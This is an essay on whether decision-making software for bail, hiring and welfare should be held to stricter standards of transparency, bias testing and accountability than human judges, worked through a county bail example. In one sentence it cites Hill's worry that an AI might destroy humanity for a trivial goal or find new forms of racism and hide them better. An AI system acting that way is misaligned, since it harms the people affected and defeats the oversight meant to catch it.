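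Judges are partly accountable for their rulings. A defendant can usually challenge a ruling, and a higher court will sometimes change it. But bias often shows only in a pattern across many rulings, and almost nobody has to answer for that pattern. People are therefore more tolerant of judges who haven't been tested for bias than accountability can justify.

The thesis is better supported for machines. When Arkansas adopted software to decide how much home care disabled people received, Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help getting out of bed, lost 20 hours of care a week, and nobody could tell her why. A court case later revealed mistakes in the software that affected people with cerebral palsy or diabetes. When a reporter asked the software's designer whether there should be a way to explain its decisions, he agreed, but compared it to dusting under his bed. He later said he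 thought explaining them was someone else's job.

### The argument against a double standard of transparency

Most of the philosophical debate about double standards concerns transparency, not bias. A decision is transparent if people can find out how or why it was made. A transparent decision can still be biased; for example, a court could publish a formula that adds six months to every sentence for group B. A program's errors may also favour no group even though nobody understands how the program works. So an argument that machines' decisions needn't be more transparent than people's is not an argument against testing machines for bias.

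Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, made the best-known case against a double standard. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces it to two premises and a conclusion, which in slightly different words are:

1. Opaque AI systems are no less transparent than human decision-makers.
2. If that is so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from them.
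3. It is therefore a mistake to demand more transparency from them.

The evidence for the first premise is that people have little access to the causes of their own decisions. A loan officer may favor a well-groomed applicant within seconds and then cite the applicant's income as the reason. A judge can list the factors behind a sentence without knowing why one counted for more than another. Yet people accept such reasons without asking for evidence of what happened in the judge's brain.

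Zerilli and colleagues explain this with a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday, we can say that she wants to save for a house and believes she spent too much last week. This explains her choice through beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls taking the "intentional stance". We could instead describe how the parts of her brain work together, which would explain her choice at the level of design. Friends, employers and courts nearly always accept the first kind of explanation.

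A program can give a similar explanation. An insurer's software could tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. She would learn what mattered and what she could change, without seeing the code. Some argue that this kind of explanation should be enough from a machine if it is all we ask of people.

Hill's summary makes the conclusion sound broader than it is. Zerilli and his co-authors support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and they think high-stakes decisions should get regular performance checks, whether people or machines make them. They also accept that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They mainly object to rules that require access to a program's inner workings when a statement of reasons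 would be enough.

People sometimes prefer human judges because they can sense things they can't put into words, but this also makes their decisions opaque. In November 2026, Zoe McCallum published a blog post arguing for being judged by a robot. In a commentary on that post, *I would rather be judged by a robot*, Downes (2026) grants that people are far more biased than AI but replies that they can sense countless variations they cannot name. What a judge senses may be a real sign of danger or may be prejudice, and if the judge can't name it, neither the judge nor the defendant can tell which it was.

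### Two situations that may justify asking more

In a 2022 reply to Zerilli and his co-authors, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued that machines should meet a higher standard of transparency in two kinds of situation.

The intentional stance can leave out important facts when the details of a design explain what went wrong. In 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people. Its software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In the language of the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. This description is true but omits the fact engineers needed most, that the software relied on a single sensor.

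Investigators look beyond stated reasons in human cases too. After an accident, they may test a pilot's blood for alcohol or ask how long the pilot had slept. But they can't examine or redesign a brain the way engineers can examine and redesign software. Günther and Kasirzadeh, like Zerilli and his co-authors, accept that important decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost. They argue that because more transparency is feasible with software, software should be held to a higher standard. They add that people design software and so bear more responsibility for its decisions than for those of other people.

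The other situation is when no honest statement of reasons is available. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a program that recognises dogs in pictures from the colour values of 1,200 pixels, which it labels x₁, x₂ and so on. Its decision might depend on a quantity such as:

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

This doesn't correspond to "has four legs" or any other belief a person could hold about a dog. A second program can produce a simple explanation that roughly matches the first program's behaviour, but if nobody understands the first program, nobody can be sure the explanation is faithful to it. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that with such systems we have to rely on explanations of their design.

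This argument is less convincing than the one about malfunctions. A rejected applicant would learn little from that formula or from a description of the network that computes it. If a decision requires reasons and a system cannot give any, the natural conclusion is that nobody should use the system for that decision. Unfaithful explanations are also not unique to machines if people misreport their own reasons.

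### What people commit themselves to by giving reasons

A person's stated reason may still be more useful than a program's, even if neither accurately describes how the decision was made. Some philosophers point out that giving a reason also commits the person to it. A recruiter who rejects someone for lack of experience and then hires someone with even less can be accused of inconsistency. To avoid this, the recruiter has to treat experience as a reason from then on, whether or not it was one before.

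Some experiments support this. In "choice blindness" studies, participants picked one of two photographs of faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other and asked why they chose it. Most didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they never made. But when participants later chose again between the same two faces, they tended to pick the one they had defended. In a similar study of opinions on policy, the changed views lasted at least a week, especially among people who had given reasons for them.

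Choosing a face is very different from sentencing, and a judge can stick to a stated reason while remaining biased. A judge who gave "a serious risk to the public" as the reason for a long sentence can go on seeing that risk more readily in some defendants than in others. A program's explanation doesn't constrain its later decisions, but an auditor can check a points-based score for consistency by running it again. The argument therefore shows that human reasons have a use which Zerilli and his co-authors overlooked, and it applies best to reasons specific enough for someone to notice when the judge departs from them.

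### Familiar and unfamiliar opacity

Hill accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people are, but disputes the other premise. He argues that we tolerate human opacity because what goes on inside people is stable, similar from one person to the next, and reasonably safe. AI systems are built from different data and instructions, and they change quickly. Some of his examples involve extreme dangers, such as an AI that destroys humanity in pursuit of a trivial goal, but he makes the same point about discrimination. He expects people to go on being racist in predictable ways, while AI may find new ways to be racist and hide them better.

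Human decision-makers are less uniform than this suggests. Manchanda and colleagues estimate that two of the Texas magistrates they studied would disagree in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger. The estimate comes from models of how the magistrates decide, because the two did not rule on the same cases. Asylum judges in the same court can differ just as widely. Hill could answer that judges err in familiar ways even if their decisions vary. A lawyer knows to worry about a judge's harshness, politics or sympathy for the defendant, but would not think to check whether an algorithm's decision depends on the seventh power of a pixel's value.

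That answer works for a large neural network but hardly applies to the tools that most courts use. A checklist with nine factors is more stable than any judge, and anyone can read it. Hill denies that he is proposing a double standard. His criterion is whether a type of decision-maker is stable, uniform and safe, not whether it is human, so it would favour the checklist.

Transparency is also a doubtful remedy for the danger he describes. Researchers can find out whether a program discriminates in a new way by testing it on a wide range of cases and comparing its scores with what happened later. They found the bias in the health-care software through such a comparison. Hill's argument therefore supports demanding bias tests of machines at least as strongly as it supports demanding explanations from them.

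### One error repeated across many employers

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) argue that arbitrary decisions do not, in general, wrong the people they affect. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces, for example, does most applicants little harm, because they can apply elsewhere. Employers have a duty not to discriminate by race or sex, but no general duty to choose efficiently. The moral problem arises when many employers buy the same program, because the same people may then be shut out of much of the job market. That is a serious harm, and an arbitrary rule cannot justify it.

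Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that a qualified person is rejected by all ten is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same program and it gives each person the same result every time, the chance is one in five. The average qualified applicant is wrongly rejected twice in both cases, but the shared program concentrates those rejections on the same people.

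Real employers share some prejudices and not others. In the large test of US employers, some companies discriminated much more than others, so it mattered where someone applied. Hiring software may reduce that variety. According to a 2021 report, more than a third of the Fortune 100 companies used the same screening product, HireVue. In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), Cathy O'Neil describes a student with bipolar disorder who applied for summer jobs at several supermarkets that used the same personality test and was rejected by all of them.

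The usual fairness tests can miss this harm. If the program in the example wrongly rejects 20% of qualified people in every group, an auditor who compares the groups' error rates will find nothing wrong.

Zerilli and colleagues doubt that scale separates machines from people, since a supreme court's ruling binds a whole country and a head of government can send thousands of soldiers to war. In their view, a decision with a wider reach has higher stakes and deserves a stricter standard, whether a person or a machine makes it. This is a good objection to rules that treat software as special merely because it is software. But a program that screens applicants for hundreds of companies has a far wider reach than any one recruiter, so by the same reasoning it should still meet a stricter standard.

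Creel and Hellman would rather break up the uniformity than make each decision less arbitrary. They suggest, for example, adding some randomness so that an applicant whom the program rejects at one company has a chance at another. This deliberately creates noise, which Kahneman and his co-authors regard as a form of error. Such noise may be worth having in hiring, where people apply many times. It would be much harder to defend in a bail court, where a defendant gets one decision and can't choose a different court.

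### When nobody is responsible, or the wrong person is

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a learning machine does. We usually blame people only for what they could foresee and control, and we can't blame a program. If a program's behaviour changes as it learns, its makers may be unable to predict what it will do, and its operator may be unable to stop it in time.

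This gap is often narrower than it seems. The makers of the health-care software may not have foreseen its racial bias, but they chose to predict costs and could have compared the predictions with patients' health. A hospital buying such software can ask whether anyone has made that comparison. The law can also make an organisation pay without proof of fault, and employers are already liable for some unintended discrimination. A society can therefore still decide who is responsible for unpredictable software, but someone has to make that decision, whereas a judge's responsibility comes with the job.

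Zerilli and his co-authors make a more radical argument. Society threatens judges and officials with disgrace or dismissal because their own motives can lead them astray, but a machine has no career, greed or pride, so it doesn't need the threat. The people around the machine do have such motives, however. A vendor may save money by skipping tests, and an agency may prefer not to know about errors that would be expensive to correct. Accountability also involves more than punishment. Tammy Dobbs needed an explanation and her hours back, even though the software had no bad motives.

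If organisations do name someone, they may pick a person with little power. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone", because the human operator absorbs the blame and shields the technology and its makers, much as part of a car collapses to protect the passengers. In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable, while the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was at fault, but the design was also at fault because it relied on one bored person to catch the software's rare mistakes.

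A clerk who has to approve every recommendation from a fraud detector can end up taking the blame for its mistakes. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, describes a pattern in which vendors sell a tool on the promise of full automation, then respond to its mistakes by pointing to fine print that says a human must always make the final decision. If the clerk has two minutes for each file and no access to the evidence, the clerk's signature protects the vendor but gives little protection to the person accused of fraud. A rule that merely requires "a human in the loop" can therefore make accountability worse by hiding the people who could fix the problem.

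### Easier to test, easier to repair

In a 2019 New York Times essay, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Sendhil Mullainathan compared two studies of bias he had worked on, one of employers and one of health-care software. To detect discrimination by employers, he and Marianne Bertrand had to send out thousands of invented résumés and wait for replies, and the results did not show how to change the recruiters' minds. In the software study, he and his colleagues found the cause of the bias in the data and built a version that greatly reduced it.

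Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein make a related legal argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). A manager accused of discrimination can deny it, perhaps sincerely. A program's designers have to choose an outcome for it to predict and data to train it on, and a court can examine both choices if the law requires the company to keep records of them. Without those records, a program may be harder to question than the manager.

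If machines cost less to test per decision than people do, it is reasonable to test them more. Suppose an audit costs $50,000 and a program scores 100,000 applicants a year. The audit then costs 50 cents per applicant. At the same price, testing a recruiter who sees 500 applicants a year would cost $100 per applicant, and the result would be less reliable. A rule that requires every test worth its cost would therefore require more testing of the program, without assuming that programs are worse.

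If machines are easier to correct than people, that is a reason to prefer them. In *AI Bias Is Correctable. Human Bias?*, an essay for the technology-policy think tank ITIF, David Moschella argues that software doesn't have to be free of bias as long as it is less biased than the people it replaces, and that companies and governments have strong incentives to correct it.

Those incentives look weaker in practice. Only a program's owner can repair it, and the owner has to know about the bias and care about it. Few New York employers seem to have published a bias audit, and although many may not have needed one, this hardly suggests that companies are eager to publish their tests. Moschella also overstates the contrast with people, since some sports officials seem to have become less biased under scrutiny. But he concedes that people should have at least as much recourse against an AI decision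 as they had before AI, a demanding condition that the Arkansas software would have failed.

### When strict tests protect a worse practice

Strict rules for decision-making software can do harm if the people who make the decisions in the meantime are more biased than the software, just as a safety rule that delays a new drug can lead to deaths that the drug would have prevented. In 2018, a committee of the British House of Lords said that no AI system should be used for decisions with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" for them. Zerilli and his co-authors object that such a rule would keep the most capable systems out of the fields that have the most to gain, while people continue to make decisions with explanations that would fail the same test.

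How much accuracy is lost by requiring interpretable programs depends on the field. If an opaque program detects cancer much better than an interpretable one, the requirement harms patients. In criminal justice, a court that insisted on a formula anyone can read would probably lose little accuracy. A formula with two facts predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did, and Manchanda and colleagues state that nobody has shown black-box models to be better than interpretable ones for such decisions.

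The delayed tool may also be no better than the judges. The New York simulations suggested that a program could greatly reduce detention, but the risk score that Wisconsin courts were already using turned out to be harsher than the judges. A county could have learned which kind of tool it was buying only by testing it. Another advantage of delay is that a public agency has the most power over a vendor before signing the contract.

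The status quo argument is an objection to tests that no tool can pass. If a tool must be perfect, or must meet several fairness standards that cannot all be met at once, every tool will fail and the judges will stay by default. Requiring the tool to do better than the judges avoids this problem, but then someone has to measure the judges too. Most rules for machines do not require that measurement, so a regulator who rejects a biased program may not know whether the judges are worse.

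### Injustices that don't show up as a gap between groups

Narayanan asks whether jailing people on the basis of COMPAS scores would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap in the tool's errors. Some philosophers of law would still say no, because jailing people for what they might do treats them as dangers to contain instead of as responsible agents. Others would object that defendants could not understand or challenge the score. Comparing groups does not address either objection.

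Comparing judges with risk scores also takes the threshold for jail as given. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson (2022) asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. People dreaded jail so much that, by their answers, only someone with an extremely high risk of serious crime should be detained, and no existing tool can identify such people. Respondents who have never been to jail may misjudge what it is like. But if the finding is even roughly right, far too many people are jailed under both judges and risk scores, and comparing the two will not reveal it.

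Narayanan's main complaint about hiring tools is that many may not work. He knows of no vendor that has let independent researchers check whether its machine-learning tool predicts job performance. Journalists who tested Retorio, which assesses applicants from video, found that digitally adding a bookshelf to the background of the same video raised the score considerably. A worthless tool could also show no disparity in an audit under New York's law. For example, a program that picked 40% of applicants at random would have a perfect impact ratio, since it would select men and women, and every ethnic group, at the same rate.

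Narayanan thinks such hiring tools do harm even without a disparity, because having to perform for a machine and guess what it rewards demeans applicants. This burden falls mostly on people applying for poorly paid work in shops and call centres. The companies that build the tools seldom use them to hire their own engineers. Fairness measures applied to one tool at a time cannot detect this difference, because the engineers are not in the data.

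He also argues that fairness is a property of a whole system of decisions, and that treating it as a property of the algorithm inside that system is the "category error" of his title. For example, after Kentucky introduced a risk assessment for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Within any one county, the two groups saw similar increases in release. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in mixed urban ones, which an audit of the formula would not have predicted.

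Most of these objections apply to people too. Judges were jailing defendants as a precaution long before risk scores existed, and Narayanan admits that job interviews are not very effective either. A rule that demanded proof of validity from software alone would be another double standard, though perhaps a justified one. His point about appeals is more specific to machines, because human review is expensive and avoiding that expense is a major reason organisations automate. In the 2010s, Dutch officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud without giving them a proper chance to appeal. The scandal brought down the government in 2021.

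Comparing how systems treat different groups has still led to improvements. Amazon abandoned a résumé screener that was biased against women, and police in England changed a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. Narayanan credits public scrutiny of discrimination for changes like these, but he objects that companies have learned to advertise a clean bias audit while nobody asks whether the product works or how to challenge it.

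### A less biased tool that nobody answers for

Suppose that a county sees 8,000 defendants a year who would stay out of trouble if released, half from group A and half from group B. Judges wrongly jail 20% of group A and 30% of group B. A tool would wrongly jail 20% and 25% while preventing just as much crime, which would cut the gap between the groups from 10 percentage points to 5. But the vendor accepts no liability, the county has appointed nobody to hear complaints, and a defendant whose file contains someone else's conviction cannot get it corrected. When judges decide, a quick review frees one in ten of the people wrongly jailed.

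| | Wrongly jailed, group A | Wrongly jailed, group B | Total | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges, before review | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 10 points |
| Judges, after review | 720 | 1,080 | 1,800 | 9 points |
| Tool, without review | 800 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 5 points |
| Tool, with the same review | 720 | 900 | 1,620 | 4.5 points |

The tool starts with 200 fewer wrongful detentions than the judges, but the lack of review erases that advantage. It still treats the two groups more equally than the judges do, partly because 80 more people from group A stay in jail. The positions in the debate lead to different advice for the county.

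| Position | Advice to the county |
|---|---|
| Accountability thesis | Wait until a named official can explain the tool's decisions, reverse them and face consequences for its errors |
| Zerilli and colleagues | Require reasons and regular performance checks from the tool and the judges alike, because the stakes are high for both |
| Günther and Kasirzadeh | Require access to the tool's design, above all if it cannot give faithful reasons |
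| Hill | Ask more of the tool if its hidden workings are less stable and predictable than a judge's, which a simple checklist's are not |
| Creel and Hellman | Find out whether the same tool also decides sentencing, parole or jobs, so that one error follows a person around |
| Matthias and Elish | Settle who is responsible in advance, and don't choose a clerk who cannot change the outcome |
| Mullainathan, Kleinberg and colleagues | Use the tool if the county can keep its data, test it and repair it |
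| Status quo argument | Don't keep the judges merely because the tool is imperfect, since their disparity is twice as large |
| Narayanan | Ask first whether these people should be in jail at all, and give every defendant a way to appeal |

Much of this advice is compatible. The county could adopt the tool and have a judge review disputed cases within two days. The judge could order a release and would have to report recurring errors to the vendor. Manchanda and colleagues consider this kind of recourse essential, partly because errors in criminal records are common. If the review worked as well as the present one, the table's last row shows the expected result. The county would wrongly jail as many people from group A as the judges do after review, and 180 fewer from group B. The tool allows for such a review, but the county would have to pay for the reviewer and persuade the vendor to cooperate.

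The main disagreement arises if the county can't or won't pay, because it must then choose between the options in the two middle rows, which leave the same number of people wrongly in jail. Someone who cares most about treating the groups equally would choose the tool. Someone who thinks the state owes every prisoner a hearing would keep the judges, even though 80 more people from group B would be wrongly jailed each year. That person would also have to explain to those 80 people why the right to complain was worth keeping when it had not freed them.
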